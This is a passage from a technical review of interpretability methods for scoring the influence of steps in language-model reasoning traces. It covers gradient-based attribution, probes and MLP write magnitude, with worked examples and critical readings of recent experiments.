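| Gradient × activation | 0.241 | h set to (0, 0) | 0.306 |
| Attribution patching | 0.080 | h replaced by (2, 2) | 0.087 |

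Gradient × activation is about a fifth too low because the curve gets steeper on the way to zero. Attribution patching is only 8% too low because it covers a shorter distance. For removal, the curvature is at most 0.25 × ‖w‖² = 0.078 and ‖h‖² is 5, so the error can't exceed half their product, 0.195. The actual error is only 0.066 because the bound assumes that h points in the direction of greatest curvature.

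The gradient norm of 0.179 estimates neither change. If we double h and halve w, the model computes the same z, removing h still lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.306, and gradient × activation is still 0.241, but the norm drops to 0.090. If we instead keep the original w and set h = (1, 2), z is zero, so removing h has no effect and gradient × activation is correctly 0. But the norm rises to 0.280, so an activation that contributes nothing gets a higher norm than one that raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.679.

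The estimate also depends on which run supplies the gradient. At h = 0 the slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the same distance gives 0.375, which is too high. Nanda takes the gradient in the run that receives the patch, so patching from run A into run B can give an estimate of a different size than patching from B into A, even though the pair of texts is the same.

### From token scores to a step score

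Combining the scores of a step's tokens and layers into one number takes several decisions, which can change the ranking of the steps.

The target comes first. It can be the answer, or it can be a later step, in which case the scores show which earlier steps that step draws on. Nikankin and colleagues use later steps. Their influence score for an earlier step i on a later step j is

I(i, j) = ‖ ∂( sum of the probabilities of the tokens in step j ) / ∂( input embeddings of step i ) ‖

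where the norm (the Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They rank steps by their mean influence on all later steps.

Summing probabilities weights tokens differently than summing log-probabilities, because the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. If an earlier step made the model write a token that still had a probability of only 0.02, that token counts 50 times less in the sum of probabilities than in the sum of log-probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. They also criticize log-probability, because it can saturate and because it can't show that a patch has raised a wrong answer along with the right one. They prefer the difference between the logits (the scores before the softmax) of a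 right and a wrong answer. That works for the fence problem, where 7 competes with 6, but a whole sentence has no single wrong alternative.

The layer where we read the activation determines which routes the gradient covers. A gradient at the input embeddings covers every fixed-text route from a token to the target. A gradient at layer 30 covers only what the token's state passes on above that layer, so it misses anything attention has already copied to later positions. But the computation from layer 30 to the target is shorter and may be closer to linear. Nanda expects the estimate to work best toward the end of a circuit and very poorly at the embeddings, because words are discrete and the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any input the model has received.

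The ranking of sentences can depend on whether token scores are summed with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose a sentence rejects the answer 20 in favour of 19, and the target is the log-probability of 19. Its five tokens might score +0.40, −0.35, +0.05, −0.08 and +0.01, with the −0.35 on "20". The signed sum is 0.03 and the sum of absolute values is 0.89. Another sentence has three tokens that score +0.04, +0.03 and +0.02, so both sums are 0.09. The second sentence therefore scores three times as high as the first by signed sum, but only about a tenth as high by absolute sum.

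The signed sum is the right measure of the effect of removing the whole sentence, because the token effects offset each other. But this cancellation also makes errors large relative to the total. If the score of +0.40 is off by a fifth, the error is 0.08, more than twice the sentence's total. The absolute sum is steadier, but it measures how much the parts of the sentence push the target in either direction, not the effect of removing the sentence.

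Contributions also cancel within a token. In the worked example, the two entries of h contribute +0.321 and −0.080, which sum to 0.241. Summing their absolute values instead would give 0.401, but that number depends on the coordinates used to write the vector. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score connections between components by taking the absolute value only after the inner product, which avoids this dependence.

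The sum estimates the effect of losing the step. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean, which estimates the effect per token and is more useful for shortening a trace to a fixed number of tokens. When tokens have equal gradient norms, Nikankin and colleagues' norm grows with step length, but more slowly than the sum. If every token has a gradient norm of 0.1, a 4-token step scores 0.2 and a 16-token step scores 0.4.

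### Near-linearity along the whole path

All these scores concern only the fixed-text effect, because the later tokens are inputs to the run and stay as written.

Gradient × input approximates even that effect only if the gradient stays roughly constant between h and the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

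F includes everything between h and the target, so it isn't enough for the component that produced h to be nearly linear. Nanda lists five sources of nonlinearity in F: the softmax in attention, the activation functions in the MLPs, the multiplication of values by attention weights, normalisation, and the final softmax. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature of the whole downstream network with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse. In Zhang and Wang's tests on short prompts, the error for the five most influential components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Errors can also be concentrated in a few components, as in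 GPT-2, where *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that how well the first-order estimate works in general remains an open problem.

Normalisation can make gradient × activation fail when h is the whole residual stream. Just before the last layer, the stream at an early reasoning token can affect a later answer only through the last attention block, whose input is normalised. The normalised input doesn't depend on the stream's length, so F stays constant as the stream is scaled down, until it is almost zero. Gradient × activation is therefore zero, even if erasing the stream would change the answer completely.

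Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general relation for LayerNorm:

sum of input scores = ( 1 − Var / (ε + Var) ) × sum of output scores

Var is the variance of the input's entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the inputs keep about one part in 100,000 of the total. At lower layers, the whole stream's score can be nonzero, because shrinking the stream there makes later layers' writes relatively larger. Nanda had expected patches to the stream near the final layer to be almost perfectly linear, but found that LayerNorm prevented this.

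Gradient attribution is more accurate for a single write than for the full residual stream, because a write is usually a small part of the stream and mostly orthogonal to the rest. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and of nearly all layers. Agreement was worse for the full residual stream and for the first MLP, whose write is large compared with the stream at that point.

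### A meaningful baseline

Gradient × activation estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero, so it measures a step's influence only if zero represents the absence of the step's information. Nothing in a transformer guarantees this. We could add a constant vector to an activation everywhere and subtract it again inside the next component without changing the model's outputs or the gradient norm, but gradient × activation would change by the inner product of the gradient and the constant. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests for this with images, using two networks that differ only in whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Raw gradients gave identical maps for both networks.

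Attribution patching also passes in the shifted model, because the constant cancels in h − h′. Another advantage is that the model actually produces the value h′. Kramár and colleagues define their interventions to exclude zeros and averages for this reason. The Bau Lab page lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for inputs, and warns that the choice can change scores dramatically.

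Attribution patching is hard to apply to reasoning traces because it needs a suitable second text. It usually compares activations position by position, and a rewritten sentence rarely has the same number of tokens as the original. Replacing 419,430 with another six-digit number would work if both split into the same number of tokens. The score would then measure how much the answer depends on *which* number the sentence gives, but would leave out the effect of everything both versions share, such as the decision to convert to decimal. Gradient × activation needs no second text, so it is easier to apply to a long trace, but it must use zero as the baseline.

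### Adding tokens and adding layers

At a single layer, the sum of the token scores is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing all those tokens together. This estimate can be wrong even if every individual score is exact, because the tokens can interact. Suppose two tokens contribute u and v, both equal to 1, and the target is their product. Removing either one lowers the target from 1 to 0, and gradient × activation correctly gives 1 for each. The scores sum to 2, but removing both tokens lowers the target by only 1.

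*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) splits the effect of removing a group of features into first-order terms, higher-order terms for each feature alone, and interaction terms between features. A 29-token sentence has 406 pairs of tokens that could interact. Zhang and Wang leave out interaction terms because they rank components that they patch one at a time, and measuring every pair would take a lot of computation. When we remove a whole step, the interactions are part of the effect we want to estimate.

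Adding scores across layers fails for the more basic reason that a later component may depend on an earlier one, so the same effect can be counted twice. Nanda notes that the scores of all heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that layer's attention output, but that the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added in this way. Suppose a write in layer 3 has size 1, an MLP in layer 10 doubles it, and the target equals the layer-10 write, which is 2. The layer-10 write gets a score of 2, and so does the layer-3 write, because its gradient includes the route through layer 10. The scores then add up to 4 for a target of 2.

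The repetition is even clearer in the residual stream. If a token's state passes unchanged through 40 layers and then adds 0.1 to the target, its score is 0.1 at each of those layers and 4.0 in total. In the ideal case, which Ali and colleagues call conservation, the scores at each layer sum to the model's output, so summing over L layers counts that output L times.

This inflates some steps more than others. Information in the stream from the first layer is counted more often than a result the model computes in layer 30, even if both have the same effect on the answer. Zhao and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. A layer's weight depends on how far its additions to the stream, averaged over the tokens of the trace, point toward the answer token in the unembedding matrix, and layers that point away get a weight of zero. In the two models for which they plot the weights, nearly all the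 weight falls on the late layers. But a reasoning token's state after the last layer can't affect a later answer, and its state one layer below has a product of zero because of normalisation. For nearly every token, those two layers therefore add nothing to the necessity score, however large their weights.

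## How gradient scores have performed on reasoning traces

The error bound on a first-order score depends on curvature, which is unknown for a real trace, so only experiments can show whether gradient scores identify the influential steps. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 papers. Nikankin and colleagues ranked whole steps by gradient norm and removed them from long traces. Zhao and colleagues compared gradient × activation with exact interventions on single tokens, then used the scores to shorten traces for training.

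### Removing steps in gradient order

Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models on problems from two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and MATH-500. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They kept a trace only if the model answered correctly with it and usually failed without it. They then deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, and dropped the trace if the model could no longer answer. For the 14B model on HARP, 3,014 of 5,280 problems passed the earlier filters, and only 1,022 passed this last one. The results therefore cover only traces whose remaining steps still lead the model to the answer.

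Finally, they cut each trace at the first point where the model could answer. On HARP, this kept an average of 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model, and removed most of the checking that reasoning models do after reaching an answer.

The procedure uses the gradient-norm influence scores defined earlier in two stages. The first stage works backward from the final step. For each step it has kept, it sorts the earlier steps by their influence on that step and keeps the top ones until they account for at least a set share of the total. If four earlier steps have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share is 70%, it keeps the first two. The share starts at 10% and rises until the kept steps pass the sufficiency test (four of five sampled answers correct) and the attainability test (perplexity not too far above the full trace's).

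In the second stage, the procedure ranks the remaining steps by their mean influence on later steps and tries to delete them one at a time, starting with the lowest. If a deletion makes the trace fail either test, the step goes to the back of the queue for another try. The procedure stops when a full pass through the queue deletes no steps, and the steps left form the core.

Nikankin and colleagues compared this with two other versions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace, picked out the steps that didn't contribute, and ranked the rest. In the other, they skipped the first stage and tried to delete all the steps in random order. The table gives the average core as a percentage of the shortened trace, so a smaller number means the procedure removed more.

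| Dataset | Order of removal | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Gradient | **23.0** | **26.4** | **27.0** | **28.1** | 26.3 |
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | **24.1** |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Gradient | **30.8** | **22.1** | **23.1** | **27.8** | **18.0** |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
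| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Removing steps in gradient order left a smaller core than removing them in random order in nine of the ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. For the 14B model on HARP, random removal reduces the shortened trace from about 60 steps to about 19, and gradient-ordered removal reduces it to about 17. The gradient helps identify steps the model can do without, but most of the reduction comes from redundancy that any order would expose.

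Some of these differences are close to the noise. On MATH-500, the 1.7-point gain for the 7B model was measured on 130 problems. Core size varied between problems with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the average has a standard error of about 1.5. The comparison between the two orders is more precise than that, because both were tested on the same problems. Nine wins out of ten would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the models share problems and three of them come from one family.

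The exception, OLMo-3 on HARP, is uncertain too. In the main results, the gradient core is 26.3%, compared with 24.1% for random order. But the paper's table of step statistics lists it as 20.1% for the same model and dataset, which would make the gradient order better there as well.

Random removal is an imperfect control for the ranking. The gradient version may gain from its first stage as well as from the deletion order in its second. The random version, however, gets more chances to pass by luck. If the model answers correctly only half the time without a certain step, five samples will still include at least four correct answers 19% of the time, and every retry is another chance to pass. Random removal retries more often because it starts with more steps in the queue, and this should shrink its core. The table may therefore understate the gradient's advantage.

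The result for Gemini is harder to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues take it as evidence that activations reveal more about importance than the text does. But Gemini's cores were 5.4 to 12.3 points larger than those from random removal, and an uninformative ranking should have done as well as random. The attainability test may explain this. If Gemini removes the filler first, the remaining text may be so terse that the model assigns it low probability, and later deletions then fail the test because perplexity is too high. Gemini could therefore produce larger cores even if it correctly identified the steps the answer depends on.

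Core size also tests a score for single steps only indirectly, because it depends on what happens when many steps are missing. Nikankin and colleagues intervened on one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, having another model paraphrase it, or replacing its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these interventions changed whether the model could answer. They then measured how far the activations of later steps moved, and found that the same steps tended to have large effects under all four interventions. Comparing these distances with each step's gradient score would test the gradient more directly than core size does.

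### Three gradient formulas, similar results

The gradient norm measures sensitivity, while gradient × input estimates the effect of removal, so one might expect gradient × input to choose better steps. Nikankin and colleagues tried both on MATH-500, along with integrated gradients computed from five points on a path starting at the trace's average token embedding.

For the 14B model, the gradient norm left a core of 27.8%, gradient × input 29.2%, and integrated gradients 26.1%, compared with 30.0% for random order. With 121 problems and standard deviations of about 14 points, each average has a standard error of about 1.3, so these differences don't establish a ranking of the formulas. The paper reports similar results for all three across the models and uses the gradient norm elsewhere because integrated gradients require much more computation.

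The formulas could still perform differently in other tests. All three scores were taken at the input embeddings, where the path to the target is longest and Nanda expected first-order estimates to be least accurate. Multiplying by the input may add little when the gradient is already a poor guide to the effect of a large change. The removal procedure also makes the scores look more alike, because it tests every deletion and reverses the harmful ones. A bad score therefore leads to some wasted attempts and a somewhat larger core, but the correct answer is always preserved.

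### Reading importance from activations

Training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, is another way to get a signal with little compute. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on labels from their gradient-based procedure. They labeled steps discarded in the first stage as removable and steps in the final core as important. They left out the steps in between, which makes the task easier than sorting all steps.

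For each step, the probe receives the residual stream of every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. With equal numbers of important and removable steps, it classified 80% to 84% correctly. When the model read the step without the question or the preceding reasoning, accuracy fell to between 57% and 76%. Gemini reached at most 60% even when it could read the whole trace. A step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the probe doesn't need the later text, whereas a gradient score does because its target is in that text.

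Since the labels came partly from gradients, the probe might have learned to predict the gradient ranking instead of removability. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order procedure, which uses no gradients. These probes reached 75% to 83% accuracy, close to the original, while probes trained on arbitrary labels stayed at 50%. The similar accuracy without gradients is evidence that the probes can predict removability, but it doesn't show how well gradients find it.

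The reported accuracies may also somewhat overstate how well the probes would do on steps from new problems. The researchers split the data by step, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and test sets. They also reported each probe's best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training. A probe on a randomly initialised network scored above chance, so some of the labels can be predicted without anything the model has learned, but probes on the trained networks did clearly better.

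When a different model read the same trace, a probe on its activations predicted the original model's labels about as well as a probe on the original model's own activations. This suggests that the probes detect something about a step's role in the argument, which any competent model would represent. It is weaker evidence that they detect how the original model used the step.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses light probes on hidden states to predict resampling-based importance scores. It reports that the probes reliably identify important sentences and take far less compute than resampling. It also argues that importance scores that can be read from activations probably reflect the model's computation rather than an artefact of how they were measured.

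That inference needs a further control. Plans and expressions of uncertainty tend to score higher than calculations when importance is measured by resampling, so a probe that recognised only sentence types would predict importance to some extent, even if the model did not use any representation of importance. Showing that the information plays a causal role would require changing it in the activations and checking whether the model treats the step differently.

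A probe must be trained on a large set of labels from interventions before it can score anything, and it may have to be retrained for another kind of problem. Once trained, it needs only the activations from one forward pass. A gradient score requires no training but needs a backward pass for every target.

### Agreement with exact interventions

Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing the first-order estimate. Their method, MIST, scores each token for necessity (how far the answer's log-probability falls when the token's state is erased) and sufficiency (how far it rises when only that state is supplied). They first computed both measures exactly for 100 MATH traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

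The exact rankings by necessity and by sufficiency had a mean Spearman correlation of −0.07, and 28% of the tokens in the top 30% of one were also in the top 30% of the other, close to the 30% expected by chance. A single gradient score therefore can't track both. Zhao and colleagues estimate each measure separately, put the estimates on the same scale within each trace, and add them with weights of 0.6 for necessity and 0.4 for sufficiency.

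They then compared the first-order estimates with the exact interventions on GSM8K traces from the same model. The table shows how much the tops of the two rankings overlap. The adjusted columns rescale this overlap so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1.

| First-order score | Top 30% shared | Adjusted | Top 50% shared | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
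| Sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

In a 100-token trace, the necessity estimate would find about 22 of the 30 most necessary tokens, while choosing 30 tokens at random would find 9. This is the clearest evidence that gradient × activation can track the effects of an intervention on reasoning text. The result is better than one might expect, because the layer-by-layer double counting described above produces a weighted sum that does not exactly match any single intervention.

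The agreement could be less impressive than it looks, because GSM8K traces usually state the final answer near the end, and erasing that number is likely to have a large effect. In the example trace that Zhao and colleagues plot, the necessity score is high on the intermediate quantities and on the final "$120". The stated answer is easy to identify with any score, and identifying it is little evidence about the steps that led there. Removing answer statements first, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would show how much agreement remains.

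Another experiment checked the size of the estimate. For one token at one layer, Zhao and colleagues shrank the residual-stream state by a fraction ε, from a slight reduction to complete removal, and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell:

D(ε) = log p(answer | original state) − log p(answer | state × (1 − ε))

If the first-order estimate were exact, the measured fall D(ε) divided by the score ∇F · h would equal ε. On eight GSM8K traces, the median ratio stayed within about 10% of ε.

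Many individual estimates can be far from the line even when the median is close to it. The sample also included only the quarter of token–layer pairs in each trace whose complete removal had the largest effect. This leaves out false alarms, where the gradient predicts a large effect but the intervention has almost none. The test supports the typical estimate for influential states in short traces from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show how often a high score is wrong, which someone using the score to pick out steps would need to know.

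### Accuracy after compression

The practical aim of MIST is to shorten reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had each model write traces for the training problems and kept those with correct answers. They shortened each trace to several lengths, from 50% to 90% of its tokens, using a score to choose which tokens to keep. They then fine-tuned the model once on the shortened and full traces together, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Finally, they tested its accuracy on new problems, using prompts that asked it to cut its reasoning by a given percentage. All the scoring methods used the same original traces.

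Zhao and colleagues took one of their baselines, a gradient norm, from Adaptive GoGI-Skip (GoGI is short for goal-gradient importance), a 2025 method by Zhuang, Wang and Sun. They computed a token's score by taking the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's state at one late layer, then summing the absolute values of its entries. They used only the scoring formula and kept a fixed share of the tokens, so the comparison doesn't test the method's dynamic skipping.

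Among the other baselines, TokenSkip uses a separate language model trained to rate token importance. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and H2O adds up the attention each token receives from the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with fine-tuning on full traces alone, averaged over prompts that asked for cuts of 10% to 50%. The number in brackets is the percentage by which the model's own output became shorter.

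| Score | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4 (21.3) | −1.3 (13.4) | +5.3 (9.3) | +1.2 (10.6) |
| TokenSkip | −4.3 (20.0) | −2.1 (10.4) | −4.1 (10.2) | −2.3 (13.8) |
| Gradient norm | −11.9 (8.9) | −9.2 (14.8) | −6.6 (3.9) | −3.8 (7.2) |
| Attention rollout | −35.1 (21.4) | −28.8 (22.5) | −4.2 (0.0) | −2.6 (8.0) |
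| H2O | −45.2 (22.0) | −32.6 (23.0) | −6.7 (4.7) | −6.6 (10.0) |

The paper's text describes the accuracy changes as percentage points, but the table's caption calls them relative changes. MIST has the best accuracy in every column. The gradient norm does far better than the attention scores on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it loses slightly more accuracy than attention rollout does. The output lengths differ, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal compression.

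These results show that MIST is useful for choosing training text, which is different from accurately predicting the effect of an intervention. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write abbreviated reasoning and work from it, so a token that mattered to the original model may not matter to the retrained one. A score can also be useful for training because the text it keeps is easy to imitate.

On MATH-500, training that included shortened traces gave higher accuracy than training on the full traces alone. Even if the importance score were perfectly faithful, there would be no reason to expect this gain. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 generated tokens, since shorter reasoning is more likely to reach an answer before the cutoff.

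The comparison with the gradient norm also changes two things at once. MIST multiplies the gradient by the activation and combines many layers, while the baseline uses a single layer near the top. The gradient at that layer captures only the influence a reasoning token can still have on the answer through the last attention block. A gradient norm from an early or middle layer would be a fairer baseline.

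Zhao and colleagues partly check this with a version of MIST that uses only the penultimate layer. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, this version and another that weights all layers equally each scored 0.8 to 4.6 points below full MIST, depending on the length the prompt asked for. Full MIST beat the gradient norm by an average of 5.0 points on the same model and benchmark, so much of that lead could come from using more layers rather than from multiplying by the activation.

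The small loss is also surprising because the necessity part of the ranking may consist largely of rounding error. If the penultimate layer means the input to the last layer, normalisation makes gradient × activation almost exactly zero there for nearly every reasoning token, and rescaling within each trace would enlarge the rounding error that remains. Accuracy still fell by only a few points, which suggests that accuracy after fine-tuning is not very sensitive to the quality of the necessity estimate. Sampling noise also makes such a small loss hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 45% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points.

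In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür instead chose which tokens to prune by intervention, using the greedy method described earlier. One version measures how much pruning lowers the probability of the answer alone, and the other measures how much it lowers the joint probability of the answer and the remaining reasoning. They pruned traces from a stronger model (Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B) and trained a weaker one (Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B) on the pruned traces.

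On GSM8K, students trained on greedily pruned traces outperformed those trained with TokenSkip, H2O or token-probability rankings at every length tested. They also did better on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. Greedy pruning is therefore a natural comparison for gradient scores, but Zhao and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür did not test a gradient ranking.

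A good approximation of greedy pruning would be valuable because it could save a lot of computation. A simple implementation of greedy pruning has to evaluate 33,825 deletions to cut a 300-token trace to 150 tokens, while MIST needs two backward passes. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also report that attention scores can predict the order in which greedy pruning removes tokens, so gradients aren't the only candidate for a faster method.

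They present their rankings as a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to deletion, and say that the rankings are not causal explanations of the model's internal computation. The same caution applies to a gradient that estimates such a ranking, since it may predict the effect of deleting a token without showing how the model used that token.

### Which tokens get high scores

When MIST retained half the tokens of GSM8K traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. Attention rollout kept 22% of the numbers, and a score that favours unpredictable tokens kept 33%. Similarly, greedy pruning of 1,000 GSM8K traces removed pronouns and other referring expressions early and kept equations and mathematical symbols far longer than random deletion would. It also removed arithmetic written in words sooner than arithmetic written in symbols.

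One method uses gradients and the other uses repeated deletion, so their agreement on this pattern gives some support to the gradient score. But a simple rule that kept every digit and operator could produce much of the same pattern without measuring anything inside the model, because the answer in grade-school arithmetic depends on the numbers. Such a rule would be a useful baseline. A better test for a gradient score is whether it distinguishes numbers that the model later uses from numbers that it writes down but never uses.

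In *GradCuit*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. Words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" have the largest gradients, ahead of numbers and answers. Their method inserts a short series of adjustable vectors between the prompt and the generated text, halfway up the model, and repeatedly changes them to make the model more likely to reach an answer that it judges correct. For each generated token, they measured the norm of the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the inserted vectors. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions), and connectives ranked highest on all three.

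The results are compatible because the gradients measure different things. MIST's gradient measures how much the answer depends on each reasoning token, while GradCuit's measures how easily the inserted vectors can change each reasoning token's probability. A connective's probability can be easy to change even if the connective has no effect on the answer.

Connectives might also score high in GradCuit simply because the model gives them lower probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives the one it writes a probability of p. The gradient of log p with respect to the difference between their logits is 1 − p. After "6 + 1 =", the model may give "7" a probability of 0.99, so the gradient is 0.01. At the start of a sentence, "so" might have a probability of 0.4 because "then" would fit just as well, and the gradient is 0.6. The connective's gradient is 60 times larger,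 even if the choice between "so" and "then" makes no difference to the argument. Comparing connectives with other tokens of similar probability would show how much of the pattern this explains.

GradCuit offers some evidence that gradients point in a useful direction. Yu and colleagues replaced the gradient updates with random ones and compared accuracy for five models on three benchmarks. Accuracy was 2.4 points higher on average with gradient updates, and it was higher in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other. But the two kinds of update also differed in size, and only the gradient version used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each update, so direction may not account for the whole gain. Even if it did, the experiment would show only that gradients help to improve a set of inserted vectors, not that they identify the reasoning steps the answer depends on.

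## MLP write magnitude: what it measures and what it assumes

Write magnitude is the length of the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream. Unlike a gradient score, it does not depend on a choice of target, such as the log-probability of the answer. Using it to measure influence assumes that large writes mark the places where the model computed something it uses later.

### From one write to a step score

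For the write m(ℓ, t) of the MLP in layer ℓ at token t, the two basic versions are

raw magnitude = ‖m(ℓ, t)‖

relative magnitude = ‖m(ℓ, t)‖ / ‖h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t)‖

Relative magnitude is the length of the MLP's write divided by the length of the residual stream just before the MLP adds to it. A write of length 10 has a relative magnitude of 2 on a stream of length 5, but 0.1 on a stream of length 100.

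A step's score is the sum of either version over all its tokens and all layers, or the mean, which divides that sum by the number of token–layer pairs. The sum favours long steps. Both favour the layers that produce the largest values. To prevent this, one can first divide each value by its layer's average over the trace.

The score takes the length of each write before adding, so it counts writes that cancel each other. If one MLP writes (3, 4) and a later one writes (−3, −4), each write has length 5 and the score rises by 10, although together they leave the stream unchanged. Vectors can also cancel within a single write, which is the sum of many neurons' output vectors. Strongly active neurons whose vectors point in opposite directions produce a short write, so length is an imperfect measure even of how active the MLP was.

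*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "magnitude analysis" for any score based on the size of a model's weights or activations. Researchers rank attention heads by the length of their output vectors, and look for redundant layers by measuring how much each one changes the residual stream. The survey presents these scores as a way to choose candidates for further inspection or intervention.

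### The case for it, and what it leaves out

Write magnitude needs no backward pass, training or second text. It can be computed as soon as the model has processed a step, while a gradient score can be computed only once the target is available. There is also some reason to expect write magnitude to work, since MLPs hold most of a model's parameters and a neuron adds a lot to the residual stream only when its input matches the pattern it responds to. Writes might therefore be larger where the model calculates 419,430 than where it produces "so the".

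However, because write magnitude has no target, it gives only one ranking of the steps, and the most influential step can depend on the target. In the fence example, deleting step 3 had the largest effect on the answer, while deleting step 2 had the largest effect on the text of step 3, so one ranking can't match both. Write magnitude also can't depend on what the model does later. The writes at sentence 32 of the running example are the same whether the model goes on to check 419,430 or never mentions it again. At best, then, write magnitude could estimate how influential a step of that kind tends to be.

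A long write has a large influence on later positions only if four things are true:

- Later writes don't cancel it.
- It is still sizeable after normalisation.
- Later positions attend to its token and take in the part of the state that contains it.
- What they take in changes the target.

### Cancellation by later writes

A write stays in the residual stream until another layer adds its opposite. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found this cancellation in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs write extreme values into the stream at a few tokens. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values of the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the stream to its normal range.

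If the early MLP writes +1,000 in some entry and the late one writes −1,000, the two writes add 2,000 to the total magnitude but cancel in the final state. The early write could still have influenced the layers in between, which can read it, but the late write is large only because it cancels a large vector.

Recorded writes allow a simple check for cancellation. The share of a write m that is left at some later layer, measured along m's own direction, is

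share left = 1 + ( m · sum of everything added since ) / ‖m‖²

If the write m is (4, 0) and later blocks have added (−3, 2) in total, the share of m left is 1 − 12/16, or a quarter. Unlike the length of m alone, this share distinguishes writes that persist from writes that later layers undo.

Opposing contributions also occur in much smaller models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. One of its features responds to newlines in code. The strongest positive direct connections to this feature came from token positions, which suggested that position controls it. But position also affected the feature through attention, and changes in one contribution almost exactly offset changes in the other (regressing one on the other gave a slope of −0.993). Their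 sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature. These are inputs to a feature, not MLP writes, but in both cases the size of one contribution doesn't show whether another offsets it.

### Equal writes at different depths

Sun and colleagues give the formula for RMSNorm, leaving out the learned scale:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in the stream. Since h is a sum of writes, a block that reads the stream receives each write m as √d · m / ‖h‖. The longer the stream at that point, the less the write contributes.

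In a model with d = 4,096, √d is 64. If layer 3 makes a write of length 2 and the stream has length 8 when layer 4 reads it, the write arrives with length 64 × 2 / 8 = 16. If the stream has length 160 when layer 30 reads it, the same write arrives with length 0.8.

How much a write counts depends on which layer reads it. A write of length 2 from layer 29 reaches layer 30 with length 0.8, the same as the one from layer 3. The early write has an advantage only because additional layers read it, and the stream is still short in those layers. No single scaling factor can therefore describe a write's effect on all later layers.

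Relative magnitude accounts for the length of the stream when the write occurs. In this example, it is about 0.25 for the write in layer 3 and 0.0125 for the one in layer 29. These values fairly describe each write's effect on the next layer, but they make the layer 3 write look 20 times as important to layer 30, which reads both at the same size.

Direction matters too. Suppose the stream is (10, 0). Adding (5, 0) makes it longer without turning it, so the normalised copy doesn't change. Adding (0, 5) turns it by about 27 degrees. Both writes have a raw magnitude of 5 and a relative magnitude of 0.5. For a small write, the change in the normalised copy is approximately

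√d · m⊥ / ‖h‖

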